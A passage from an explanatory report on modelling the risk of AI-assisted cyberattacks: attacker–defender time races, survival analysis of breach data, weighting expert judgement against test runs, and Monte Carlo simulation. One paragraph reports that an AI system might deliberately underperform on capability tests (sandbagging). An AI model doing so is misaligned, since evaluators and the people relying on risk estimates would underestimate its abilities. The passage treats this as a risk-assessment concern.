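In the running example, the attackers' invented median time is 10 hours and the defenders' is 24, also invented. An exponentially distributed time with median $m$ has a rate of $\ln 2 / m$, so the rates are 0.069 and 0.029 per hour, and the attackers finish first 71 percent of the time.

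An exponential time is more likely to fall in the first hour than in any later one, which is implausible for an attack with dozens of steps. The lognormal distribution is usually a better choice. It assumes that the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution, so very short times are rare and a few cases take very long. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs. If the medians are $m_A$ and $m_D$ and the log standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_D$, then

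$$P(T_A < T_D) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln m_D - \ln m_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_D^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

Suppose the log standard deviation is 1.0 for the attackers and 1.2 for the defenders (also invented). Half the attackers would then finish within 10 hours and nine in ten within 36, while the defenders would contain half of intrusions within 24 hours and nine in ten within 112. The formula gives Φ(0.875/1.562) = Φ(0.56), which is again 71 percent. If AI cuts the attackers' median to 2 hours, the result rises to 94 percent.

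Schwartau's rule, applied to the medians, would class this firm simply as insecure. If the defenders cut their median to 9 hours, the rule would class the firm as secure, even though the attackers would still win 47 percent of the time.

The formula also assumes that the two times are independent, but attackers who work faster may make more noise and set off alarms sooner. If the logarithms of the two times had a correlation of 0.5, the attackers' chance of finishing first would rise from 71 to 78 percent. It would rise because the attackers have the shorter median time, and the correlation makes random variation less likely to reverse the order.

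A race suits thieves, who are done once they have the records. Spies who want to go on reading a firm's mail have no finishing line, and for them the share of time they control the system is more informative. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, model this as a game in which an attacker strikes every $t_A$ days and a defender checks the system every $t_D$ days. If the defender checks often enough, the share of time the system is safe is

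$$\frac{t_A - t_D/2 - d - r}{t_A},$$

where $d$ is detection time and $r$ reaction time. With an attack every 30 days, a check every 4, and one day each for detection and reaction (invented figures), the share is 87 percent. Protection time does not appear in the formula, so in this case the defender gains more from quicker detection and reaction than from stronger walls.

### Current figures

Most of the current figures come from companies that sell security products or services, and they cover different groups of victims. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers only the attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes a study of 602 breached organisations by IBM, which sells security software, and the Ponemon Institute. Those breaches occurred between March 2025 and February 2026, according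 to the law firm Alston & Bird. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* summarises the study's response times.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is broader, drawing on almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, with data from October 2024 to November 2025. Qualys, which sells patching tools, contributed data on how fast firms fix flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), a post on the Qualys blog, describes these data. The best-known figure for attackers' speed comes from CrowdStrike (2026), which sells defensive software and relies on its own observations.

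| What the clock measures | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion to detection | Median 14 days | Mandiant |
| Breach to identification | Mean 183 days | IBM's study, in SecureWorld |
| Identification to containment | Mean 64 days | IBM's study, in SecureWorld |
| Full repair of a flaw that attackers are known to exploit | Median 43 days | Verizon |
| Criminals' first access to their first move elsewhere in the network | Average 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |

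None of these figures fits the containment node. Mandiant's figure measures the time to detection and excludes the time defenders then take to react. CrowdStrike's "breakout time" ends when the attackers move deeper into the network, which may be long before they have stolen anything. In one intrusion, however, they began taking data within four minutes of getting in.

The choice of median response time also matters far more than the choice between exponential and lognormal distributions. If the defenders' median were Mandiant's 14 days instead of 24 hours, the attackers would win 99 percent of the time. The invented 24 hours describes a firm that watches its network closely. An analyst would need evidence that a real firm is that quick, because published figures suggest many are not.

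The companies' commercial interests affect how they interpret the numbers more than the numbers themselves. Abbasi, for example, concludes that manual patching can't keep up and that firms need automated repair, the kind of product Qualys sells. The growing backlog he describes is consistent with that conclusion, but also with firms fixing the flaws that matter most to them and leaving the rest.

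### Averages and slow organisations

IBM's study reports means, while Mandiant reports medians, and long delays push a mean far above the median. For a lognormal time, the mean is the median multiplied by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. In the running example, the defenders' median time is 24 hours and their mean is 49 hours. Using the mean in place of the median in the formula would give 85 percent instead of 71 percent.

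A median is easy to mistake for a mean. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives Verizon's 43 days as a "mean time to full resolution", although Verizon reports it as a median. If 43 days were the mean and the log standard deviation were 1.2, the median would be 21 days.

Farhang and Grossklags studied the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of breach reports. Of 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malware, only 150 had an exact discovery time. The mean was 198 days, but defenders discovered about 72 percent of the intrusions sooner than that. A lognormal distribution with those two properties has a median of about 100 days and a log standard deviation of about 1.2. It matches the database in putting a third of discoveries within 60 days. But it puts only 8 percent within 20 days, compared with 23 percent in the database, so a single smooth curve evidently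 misses some of the very quick discoveries.

A median can also hide differences between organisations. Suppose half of all firms have a median containment time of 6 hours and the other half 96 hours, with the same spread as before. Attackers with a median of 10 hours would beat the fast firms 37 percent of the time and the slow ones 93 percent, so the average of 65 percent would be much too high for the fast firms and much too low for the slow ones.

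Changes in the mix of cases can look like changes in detection speed. Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 between 2024 and 2025, probably because its investigators saw many cases of espionage and of North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. Both types had a median of 122 days. An analyst modelling criminals who steal customer records should look for figures that exclude both types.

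### Intrusions that the data leave out

Investigators can only time the intrusions that someone noticed. If defenders never noticed one intrusion in five (an invented share), the attackers would succeed in all of those, and the node's probability would rise from 71 to 77 percent. Even when someone does notice, the start date may be lost. Mandiant found that intrusions with the stealthy backdoor BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while firms typically keep their logs for 90 days.

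Leaving out unnoticed intrusions makes defenders look faster than they are. Studies of breaches also leave out intrusions that defenders stopped before any data got out, which makes defenders look slower. Farhang and Grossklags found only five incidents with an exact time for the data theft, and the theft generally came before discovery. This is weak evidence that attackers usually win, because a database of breaches is unlikely to include intrusions that defenders stopped in time.

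In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers, usually because they wanted to be paid. Dwell time in those cases measures how quickly the attackers worked, so it would fall if AI made them faster, even if the defenders had not improved. The defenders' own detection time is unknown in these cases, except that it would have been longer than the attack.

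Record-keeping adds further errors. In the VERIS database, containment time should run from the first compromise, but Farhang and Grossklags found many entries where it was shorter than the discovery time. One intrusion had a discovery time of six months and a containment time of eight days. Farhang and Grossklags suspect that people often entered the time spent on recovery instead, and they judged the timing data too limited for robust conclusions.

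### Unfinished cases

At any cut-off date, some intrusions are still running and some flaws are still open. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning the analyst knows only that the response time is longer than a certain value. Farhang and Grossklags cite a test of antivirus software by the security company Damballa, in which 15 percent of more than 200,000 malware samples were still undetected after 180 days. Those samples have no detection time to average, and dropping them would remove the slowest cases.

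Survival analysis keeps them in. The Kaplan–Meier method, the most common version, estimates the share of cases still open after time $t$ as

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number that ended at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ the number still under observation just before. An unfinished case counts in $n_i$ for as long as anyone was watching it, and then drops out.

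Suppose the firm in the running example hires testers to stage ten intrusions of up to 48 hours each (all results are invented). Staging intrusions also avoids the problem of intrusions going unnoticed, because the testers know when they got in.

| Hours after access | Exercises running | What happened | Share not yet contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Contained | 90% |
| 8 | 9 | Contained | 80% |
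| 11 | 8 | Contained | 70% |
| 12 | 7 | Testers stopped early | 70% |
| 18 | 6 | Contained | 58% |
| 24 | 5 | Contained | 47% |
| 40 | 4 | Contained | 35% |
| 46 | 3 | Contained | 23% |
| 48 | 2 | Time ran out on both | 23% |

The estimated median time to containment is 24 hours, when the share of intrusions not yet contained first falls below half. The median for the seven contained intrusions alone is 18 hours, and using it would lower the attackers' chance from 71 to 65 percent.

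To get a full distribution, the analyst can fit a lognormal curve by maximum likelihood. Each contained intrusion contributes the probability density at its containment time, and each uncontained one contributes the probability of lasting at least as long as it was observed. For these ten exercises, the fitted median is about 24 hours and the log standard deviation is about 1.2, which are the values used in the race calculation.

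Both methods assume that cases drop out for reasons unrelated to how long they would have lasted. That holds if the testers stopped at 12 hours because of a scheduling problem, but if they stopped because the defenders were obviously nowhere near finding them, the estimated response time is too short. The ransomware cases in which the criminals announced themselves may also violate this assumption, because attackers who expect slow defenders may take their time.

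Verizon and Qualys apply survival analysis to patching. Abbasi reports that 35 percent of cases of known-exploited flaws were still open 28 days after the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaws, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days. The two figures are compatible because the first is measured from CISA's listing, while the median is measured from detection and includes only cases that were closed.

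A survival curve for patching gives the likelihood that a flaw is still open when an attack arrives. For an attack 28 days after the listing, that likelihood is 35 percent. If a firm has three such flaws and they are independent, the chance that at least one is open is 73 percent. Faster patching wouldn't stop every attack, however. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at about minus 7 days, so attackers on average strike about a week before a patch exists.

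### When both sides change speed

Response times go out of date as quickly as capability scores do. CrowdStrike reports that criminals' breakout was 65 percent faster in 2025 than in 2024. According to Kutscher, the median time between one criminal group gaining access and handing it to a second group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

These trends do not measure AI uplift, though CrowdStrike attributes much of the acceleration to AI. The hand-off became faster largely because criminal groups began working together directly instead of selling access on underground markets. Kutscher adds that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. But Jackson and colleagues describe an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work faster than human teams could. A dataset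 that ends in 2025 would contain few such attacks.

Defenders also use AI. Fortra (2026), a security vendor, cites IBM's finding that organisations using AI and automation across their security operations contained incidents 65 days faster than those using none. Part of that gap may exist because well-run organisations are more likely to buy such tools.

The medians affect the result of the lognormal formula only through their ratio. If AI made both sides five times as fast, the medians would be 2 and 4.8 hours and the attackers' chance would still be 71 percent. If it made the attackers five times as fast but cut the defenders' time by only a quarter, to 18 hours, the attackers' chance would rise to 92 percent.

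Some defensive steps may not speed up at all. Verizon suggested, in Abbasi's account, that patching may have a "speed of light", a limit set by human review and approval. The same could apply to containment. If the firm always requires a two-hour approval before disconnecting a server, attackers with a median time of 2 hours will win at least half the time, however good the firm's detection is.

### What the experts still have to supply

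The staged intrusions provide evidence about the defenders, but no comparable evidence supports the 10-hour figure for the attackers. AISI's test network had no defenders, so even a record of how long each successful run took would show only how fast an AI system works when it doesn't have to hide. Experts would have to judge how much longer a real attack takes, whether the testers in the staged intrusions behaved like real criminals, and how many intrusions the firm would never notice.

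A question about counts works well here, as it did for access: "Of every 100 intrusions like this one, how many would the firm contain within 6 hours, within 24 hours and within a week?" Suppose an expert answers 12, 50 and 85. The first two answers fit a lognormal distribution with a median of 24 hours and a log standard deviation of 1.2, but under that distribution the firm would contain 95 within a week. Her lower answer suggests that she expects some intrusions to go unnoticed for a long time, and the analyst should ask her about those separately.

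The running example uses 71 percent for the containment node. With a 20 percent chance of access and a 58 percent chance of technical completion, this raises a campaign's chance of success from 5.8 to 8.3 percent. The chance of at least one success in 20 independent campaigns rises from 70 to 82 percent.

The 71 percent already includes the variation from one intrusion to the next, which is aleatory. The epistemic uncertainty is about the medians and spreads. From ten exercises, we can be 90 percent confident only that the defenders' median is between roughly 12 and 48 hours. Across that range, the node's probability varies from 55 to 84 percent and the annual chance from 73 to 87 percent, even if the attackers' median is exactly 10 hours.

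## Updating expert judgement with measured results

Technical completion is the only node in the running example with direct evidence from both testing and experts. AISI's test had 6 successes in 10 runs, and experts have views on how often attackers would finish the same work at a real firm. So far the example has used only the test, which gives the node a probability of 58 percent.

### Adding test runs to an expert's estimate

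Bayes' rule combines the two sources. If $\theta$ is the chance of technical completion, then

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The prior, $p(\theta)$, describes what the expert believed before the test. The likelihood, $p(\text{data} \mid \theta)$, is the chance of the test result for each possible value of $\theta$. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the updated belief. Touzet and colleagues describe this as a way to combine expert judgement with limited data, such as a new model evaluation.

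Suppose an expert who hasn't seen the test result puts the node at 30 percent, and the analyst treats her estimate as worth ten observations (both figures invented). Ten is then the equivalent sample size of the estimate. Ten observations at 30 percent are three successes and seven failures, or Beta(3, 7), and the analyst simply adds the real runs:

$$\text{Beta}(3 + 6,\; 7 + 4) = \text{Beta}(9, 11).$$

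The mean is 45 percent, halfway between the expert's estimate of 30 percent and the measured 60 percent, because each source counts as ten observations. If the expert's estimate counted as 40 observations, the mean would be 36 percent.

The equivalent sample size should follow from the expert's range. Beta(3, 7) has a 90 percent range of about 10 to 55 percent, so an expert who gives roughly that range is claiming about as much knowledge as ten observations would provide. If she had said 25 to 35 percent, she would be claiming the equivalent of about 226 observations, and the test would move her estimate only from 30 to 31 percent. Overconfidence is therefore especially harmful at a node with data, because it stops the data from correcting her estimate.

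Jackson and colleagues suggest setting the weight from the expert's stated confidence and then updating it with field data. They mention the expectation maximization algorithm for handling the gaps that incident records often have. The algorithm fills each gap with probabilities. Suppose a record shows that an intrusion ended in damage but not whether the attackers had the AI system. If current estimates put the chance that they had it at 60 percent, the algorithm counts the record as 0.6 of a case with the system and 0.4 of a case without. It then re-estimates the probabilities from all the records and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

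### How ecologists set the weights

Ecologists have faced the same problem for longer. Low Choy, O'Leary and Mengersen (2009), in *Elicitation by design in ecology*, recommend combining data with prior information when the data are few or unrepresentative. AISI's data are both, because they come from only ten runs on one network.

Jackson and colleagues cite as their precedent a model of native fish in the Goulburn Catchment, a river system in Victoria, Australia. Pollino, Woodberry and colleagues (2007) observed in *Parameterisation and evaluation of a Bayesian network* that many Bayesian networks for environmental management relied on experts alone, that data alone were often too limited, and that there was little formal guidance on combining the two. *Bayesian decision networks*, a conference paper on the same kind of model, more bluntly called the networks' supposed scientific advantages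 questionable unless ecologists made better use of their data.

An early version of the fish model had 949 records from 23 sites, but some sites had as few as three. The experts said how confident they were about each node, and the modellers converted this into an equivalent sample size. In one set of trials, they started at 10 for the more confident judgements and 5 for the others. They then added the data and checked how far the probabilities moved. They gave the experts more weight if the change seemed unrealistically large, and less if little changed. After several rounds, the experts' judgement on water quality counted as 24 observations and their judgement on the physical habitat as only one.

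This procedure makes good use of experts who know the river, and it is practical when a network has dozens of tables to fill. But it lets the experts' expectations determine how much the data count. An analyst who gives the experts more weight whenever a test result surprises the experts will learn only from results they already expected. For an AI threat model, it is safer to fix the weight before anyone sees the score and to record the reason for any later change.

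### Counting each run as less than one observation

The estimate of 45 percent gives the test too much weight. It counts ten runs on AISI's network as ten intrusions at the firm, although the network had no security software to get past. With 1,000 runs and the same success rate, the posterior mean would be almost 60 percent, and the expert's doubts about real firms would hardly affect it.

One remedy is to give each run less weight. Medical statisticians do this when they have data from an earlier trial that resembles the current one but isn't identical. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed a "power prior", which raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power $a$ between 0 and 1:

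$$p(\theta \mid D, a) \propto L(\theta \mid D)^{a}\, p(\theta).$$

At $a = 0$ the analyst ignores the data, and at $a = 1$ she is back to ordinary updating. For successes and failures, the formula in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* amounts to multiplying both counts by $a$ before adding them to the Beta distribution. If each run counts as 0.3 of an observation (an invented discount), the result is

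$$\text{Beta}(3 + 0.3 \times 6,\; 7 + 0.3 \times 4) = \text{Beta}(4.8, 8.2),$$

with a mean of 37 percent. The ten runs now count for as much as three.

*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, which applies the method to two drug trials, gives two reasons to discount the older data. A very large old dataset can outweigh a small new one, and the two samples may differ in protocol or recruitment. Both reasons apply to AI evaluations, because automated runs can easily produce large datasets and test networks differ from real ones.

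According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the main criticism of the method is that the weight is hard to choose. Clustering is one possible basis. The design effect would produce a discount of 0.3 if runs on the same network had a correlation of about 0.26, but nobody has measured that correlation for AISI's network. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests trying several fixed values. Here, a discount of 0.1 gives 33 percent and one of 0.5 gives 40 percent, so the choice of value matters less than the decision to discount at all.

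A more serious objection is that the discount reduces the test's weight but doesn't correct for any gap between what the test measures and the real success rate. If 1,000 runs had produced 600 successes, the power prior would still give 59 percent. That estimate is reasonable if the test is a noisy measure of the real success rate, but wrong if the test precisely measures success at an easier task.

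### Multiplying by a transfer factor

A transfer factor corrects the success rate itself:

$$\theta_{\text{real}} = t \times \theta_{\text{test}}.$$

The test result alone, with a uniform prior, gives Beta(7, 5) for $\theta_{\text{test}}$. The experts then judge $t$, the ratio of the real success rate to the test rate. A suitable question would be "Suppose attackers with this system finish the test in 60 of 100 runs. If nobody interrupted them, in how many of 100 intrusions at firms like this one would they finish the same work?" An answer of 30 implies $t = 0.5$.

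In the running example, the experts' answers give Beta(5, 5) for the factor (invented). Its mean is 0.5 and its 90 percent range is about 0.25 to 0.75. If the factor and the test rate are independent, the mean for the node is

$$\frac{7}{12} \times \frac{5}{10} \approx 29\%.$$

More test runs would now narrow the uncertainty about the test rate without moving the estimate towards 60 percent. With 600 successes in 1,000 runs, the mean would be 30 percent.

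The table below compares the methods. Its last column uses only the mean of each node, with a 20 percent chance of access, a 71 percent chance of finishing before containment and 20 independent campaigns.

| Method for technical completion | Mean | 90% range | Annual chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 30% | 10–55% | 58% |
| Expert plus ten full observations | 45% | 27–63% | 73% |
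| Expert plus runs counted at 0.3 each | 37% | 17–59% | 66% |
| Test rate times transfer factor | 29% | 12–49% | 57% |

The running example uses the transfer factor because the test is known to be easier than an attack on the firm. The firm has security software, which makes the attack harder, and testing without it cannot show by how much. Asking for a ratio also makes the experts state how much harder they think a real firm is to attack, so others can challenge that number. The power prior would be better if the analyst did not know whether the test was too easy or too hard, or if her main worry was that ten runs on one network are nearly the same run repeated.

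An analyst with both worries could use both methods. Weighting each run at 0.3 before applying the transfer factor gives a mean of 28 percent and raises the standard deviation from 11 to 13.5 percentage points. But using both would count the same uncertainty twice if the experts had already widened their range for the factor to allow for differences between networks.

Modelling the transfer factor as Beta(5, 5) assumes that a real firm is never easier to attack than the test network, because a Beta distribution can't exceed 1. An analyst who thinks a firm could be easier to attack, perhaps because it has neglected basic security, needs a distribution that extends above 1 and a cap that keeps the resulting probability from exceeding 100 percent.

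A factor judged at one test score may be wrong at another. Suppose a later AI system passes the test 95 percent of the time. A constant ratio of 0.5 would put its real success rate at 48 percent. If the firm's defences instead reduce the odds of success by a constant proportion, the rate would be 84 percent. Both assumptions fit the expert's answer of 30 in 100 for the present system, so the analyst should ask the expert again when the score changes much.

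There is also little evidence to check the experts' answers against. Touzet and colleagues list validated mappings from laboratory evaluations to real-world risk as a priority for future work. Until researchers have measured the same systems in tests and in realistic conditions, a transfer factor is a judgement about how test results carry over, so its range should be wide.

### Treating the test as a diagnostic sign

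When an evaluation reports only a pass or a fail, an analyst can treat the result as evidence about whether the AI system can do the same kind of work outside the test, which she can't observe directly. In the threat model, this capability is a hidden node with an arrow running from it to the test result.

Suppose the experts give a 30 percent chance that the system is capable. A capable system passes the test 80 percent of the time, and one that isn't capable passes 20 percent of the time, perhaps because it has seen the solution or found a loophole (all figures invented). After a pass, the chance that the system is capable is

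$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 63\%.$$

After a failure, it is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.56), or about 10 percent.

That 63 percent is the chance that the system is capable, not the chance of technical completion. If attackers would finish the work 50 percent of the time with a capable system and 5 percent of the time otherwise (also invented figures), the technical completion node's probability would be 0.63 × 50% + 0.37 × 5%, or 33 percent.

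The approach depends heavily on what counts as a pass. In the method of Murray and colleagues, an AI system can "solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. Six successes in 10 runs would fail by that standard but pass under a rule of "at least half". The analyst should choose the rule before the test and ask for the two pass rates under that rule. Reducing the result to pass or fail also loses information, since 6 in 10 and 10 in 10 would both pass under the looser rule. When a result is a rate, the transfer factor is usually better.

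Diagnostic nodes are most useful for handling flawed tests. Jackson and colleagues note that evaluations typically establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so a failure is often weaker evidence than a pass. If poor prompting or weak tools made capable systems fail 50 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, a failure would lower the probability that a system is capable only to 21 percent, rather than 10 percent.

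### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the system passes a second benchmark with the same pass rates. If the two results are independent once we know whether the system is capable, the analyst can update again:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8^2}{0.3 \times 0.8^2 + 0.7 \times 0.2^2} \approx 87\%.$$

But if the second benchmark measures the same narrow skill with similar puzzles, a system that passes one will pass the other whether or not it is capable of real attacks. The second pass then adds no information, and the probability stays at 63 percent. Most pairs of benchmarks fall in between. If there were an even chance that the second test repeated the result of the first, two passes would give 72 percent.

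The error can also make the risk look too low. Treating two failures as independent would lower the estimated probability that the system has the capability to under 3 percent, but it should stay at 10 percent if both happened because the testers used the same weak set-up. Murray and colleagues regard this as a potentially huge problem for risk models in general. Testers may not draw out a system's full ability, or the system may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Either would lower many scores at once and make every model that relies on them underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that if analysts represented this possibility explicitly, its probability would matter more than any other number in the models.

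A Bayesian network can prevent the double counting with a shared parent node, such as "skill at this type of puzzle" or "quality of the test set-up", with arrows to both results. However, it is difficult to estimate how strongly the results depend on that parent. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning one benchmark to each node. They say that using several would require experts to judge every combination of results or to supply a correlation. They plan to explore models that estimate one underlying ability from many scores. Until such models exist, using only the most relevant benchmark is sensible, although it discards evidence.

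The same error can occur with only one benchmark. In Murray and colleagues' method, experts estimate each step for an AI system that can solve a given task, so their answers already reflect the capability score. An analyst who then updated those answers with the score would count it twice. Suppose an expert starts at 30 percent, learns that the system passed, and correctly revises her estimate to 63 percent. If the analyst takes 63 percent as a prior and updates on the same pass again, the result is 87 percent, the same as with two identical benchmarks.

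One safeguard is to collect estimates before releasing the score, but this is difficult when the score is public, because anyone qualified to judge the node has probably seen AISI's result. The analyst then has two defensible options. She can tell every expert the score and treat their answers as final, or she can ask only for the transfer factor, which experts can judge even if they know the score. This is another reason to use the transfer factor in the running example.

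It also means the expert's direct estimate of 30 percent shouldn't go back into the calculation. That estimate is close to the 29 percent from the transfer factor, but the agreement would be weak confirmation even if the numbers were real, because both would depend on the same people's sense of how hard firms are to attack.

### When the sources disagree

An analyst can check for conflict between the expert and the test by calculating how likely the test result would be under the expert's distribution. Beta(3, 7) gives an 11 percent chance of six or more successes in ten runs, so the result is only mildly surprising. Suppose another expert puts the node at 10 percent and claims the equivalent of 50 observations. Her distribution gives the same result a chance of about 1 in 1,300. Bayes' rule would still combine the two into Beta(11, 49), which has a mean of 18 percent and a fairly narrow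 range. Neither source supports that figure, and the narrow range hides the conflict between them.

The expert's estimate and the measured result often refer to different things. The expert may have pictured alert defenders, a single attempt with a small budget or an earlier version of the model. She may have estimated the success of the whole campaign instead of one step. The evaluators may have counted runs that exploited a flaw in the test. In the Goulburn fish model, probabilities that the data had pushed outside the experts' acceptable range were flagged so that the experts could decide whether to accept the change. For an AI evaluation, the evaluators should also re-examine their test, and the experts should re-examine their reasons.

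If the experts still disagree, it is probably about whether the test is relevant. Some may think the firm is about as easy to attack as the test network, which would put technical completion near 60 percent. Others may think ordinary security software would block most attempts, which would put it near 10 percent. The analyst should keep both hypotheses and give each a weight, rather than average them to 35 percent, because neither group believes the rate is near 35 percent.

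Averaging the hypotheses before calculating the risk also changes the result. With technical completion at the average of 35 percent, the annual chance of at least one success is 64 percent. Calculated separately, the chance is 25 percent under one hypothesis and 83 percent under the other, and the average with equal weights is 54 percent. The separate figures are more useful to the firm than either average because they show how much the risk depends on the security software.

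For the same reason, Beta(5, 5) would be the wrong distribution for the transfer factor if the experts were split this way. It puts most of its probability near 0.5, where almost no expert's estimate would be. A mixture with one peak near 1 and another near 0.17 would represent their views better.

Keeping the hypotheses separate also shows which new evidence would help decide between them. Suppose the firm lets evaluators run the AI system once on a copy of its network, with the usual security software installed. A success is six times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so it would raise the weight on the first from 50 to 86 percent. A failure would lower that weight to 31 percent. Another hundred runs on the original test network would barely change the weights.

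## Carrying uncertainty through to the final estimate

The running example now has distributions for three of its inputs, but the annual figure of 57 percent is based only on their means. Using the full distributions in the calculation gives a range for the result and shifts its central value.

### Monte Carlo simulation step by step

Monte Carlo simulation means calculating a result many times with inputs drawn from their distributions. The running example has four inputs:

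| Input | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Beta(4, 16) | 20% | 8.7 points | Three invented expert estimates |
| Success in the test | Beta(7, 5) | 58% | 13.7 points | 6 successes in 10 real runs |
| Transfer factor | Beta(5, 5) | 0.5 | 0.15 | Invented expert estimates |
| Finishing before containment | Fixed | 71.2% | None | Invented attack and response times |

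The procedure is:

1. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
2. Multiply the three values together and then by 0.712. The result is one possible success rate for a campaign.
3. Store the result and repeat, perhaps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the stored results and read off the mean, the spread and the percentiles.

Three draws might look like this:

| Access | Test | Transfer factor | Success rate per campaign |
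|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 65% | 0.40 | 2.2% |
| 24% | 50% | 0.55 | 4.7% |
| 33% | 70% | 0.62 | 10.2% |

Over many draws, the mean is 4.2 percent and the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points. The median is about 3.6 percent, and 90 percent of the results lie between about 1.1 and 9.0 percent. The mean is above the median because a few draws combine high values of all three inputs.

With 10,000 draws, the mean has a sampling error of about 0.025 percentage points (2.5 divided by the square root of 10,000). A million draws would reduce that error but would not change the range of 1.1 to 9.0 percent, which comes from uncertainty in the inputs. Touzet and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as the method's main weakness, along with the computing time it can take.

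### From one campaign to a year

The three uncertain inputs are unknown facts about this kind of attack on this firm, and they are the same for all 20 campaigns in the year. If the firm is easier to get into than the experts thought, it is easier in every campaign. The analyst should therefore take one success rate from each draw and use it in the earlier formula for all 20 campaigns.

The annual chance averages 52 percent over all the draws, five points lower than if it is calculated from the mean success rate. This is because the annual chance rises more and more slowly as the success rate increases. For example, if the rate were equally likely to be 2 or 6 percent, the annual chance would be either 33 or 71 percent, an average of 52 percent. Using the mean rate of 4 percent would instead give 56 percent.

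If the simulation instead draws new inputs for every campaign, the errors largely cancel within each simulated year, as if the firm were easier to attack than expected in March and harder in April, and the estimate returns to 57 percent. This mistake is easy to make and may go unnoticed, because the code still runs and the result looks plausible.

The mistake has a larger effect on the chance of a very bad year, and in the opposite direction:

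| Success rate used | At least one success | At least two | At least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (5th percentile, 1.1%) | 20% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| Median (3.6%) | 52% | 16% | 0.5% |
| High (95th percentile, 9.0%) | 85% | 55% | 10% |
| One unknown rate for the whole year | 52% | 21% | 2.2% |
| Mean rate inserted, or a new rate for every campaign | 57% | 20% | 0.8% |

Four or more successes are over two and a half times as likely when the campaigns share one unknown rate as when they don't. The expected number of successes is 0.83 a year in both cases, but with a shared rate the successes tend to come together.

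Drawing a new value for every campaign is appropriate for anything that changes between campaigns, such as which criminal group is attacking. That variation is aleatory, while uncertainty about the firm's true weakness is epistemic. Analysts separate the two with nested loops. The outer loop draws values for the unknown quantities. The inner loop holds those values fixed and simulates many years, drawing whatever would vary even if the rates were known, such as whether a campaign gets in and how long the defenders take to respond.

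*Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes this "2D" simulation for food safety. The analyst first draws a mean and a variance for the whole population, then samples individual values from that population. Reactor analysts do the same to get bounds on a probability of failure, as in *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024).

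The running example needs only the outer loop, because the formula for 20 campaigns calculates what an inner loop would simulate, and the 71.2 percent already averages over fast and slow responses. An inner loop is needed when the damage varies from one success to the next, or when attackers learn from failed campaigns. A thousand outer draws with a thousand simulated years each add up to a million simulated years, which is quick for a model this small but slow for one that takes minutes per run.

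The first three rows of the table are points on three separate risk curves, one for each assumed success rate. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (1996), who ranked treatments of uncertainty from level 0, identifying the hazard, to level 5, a family of risk curves. Level 4 is a single curve that blends both kinds of uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the higher levels when the stakes are high. With the family of curves, the firm can see that better information could move the 52 percent a long way in either direction, which it could not see from a single curve.

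### Inputs that rise and fall together

The simulation has so far drawn access and the transfer factor independently. Both, however, depend partly on how well the firm protects itself, and an expert who thinks that firms like this one are careless will probably give high answers to both questions. If the two estimates have a correlation of $\rho$, the mean of their product is

$$E[AF] = \mu_A \mu_F + \rho\, \sigma_A \sigma_F ,$$

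where $A$ is access, $F$ the transfer factor, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.087 × 0.151, or about 0.11 instead of 0.10. The mean success rate per campaign rises by about 10 percent, from 4.2 to 4.6 percent. The standard deviation rises more, from 2.5 to over 3 points, because high values now tend to coincide.

A correction of one tenth is small compared with the other uncertainties here, but the effect grows with the number of steps. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a success rate of either 70 or 90 percent, and the analyst thinks both rates are equally likely (invented figures). If the rates are independent across steps, the chance of completing all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11 percent. If a common cause makes the rate 70 percent for every step or 90 percent for every step, the chance is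 19 percent.

Dependence between back-ups can be disastrous when the analyst is relying on them. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021), a paper on software for tracking uncertainty, gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant. The operators kept several back-up generators in the same place, so one flood removed the planned redundancy.

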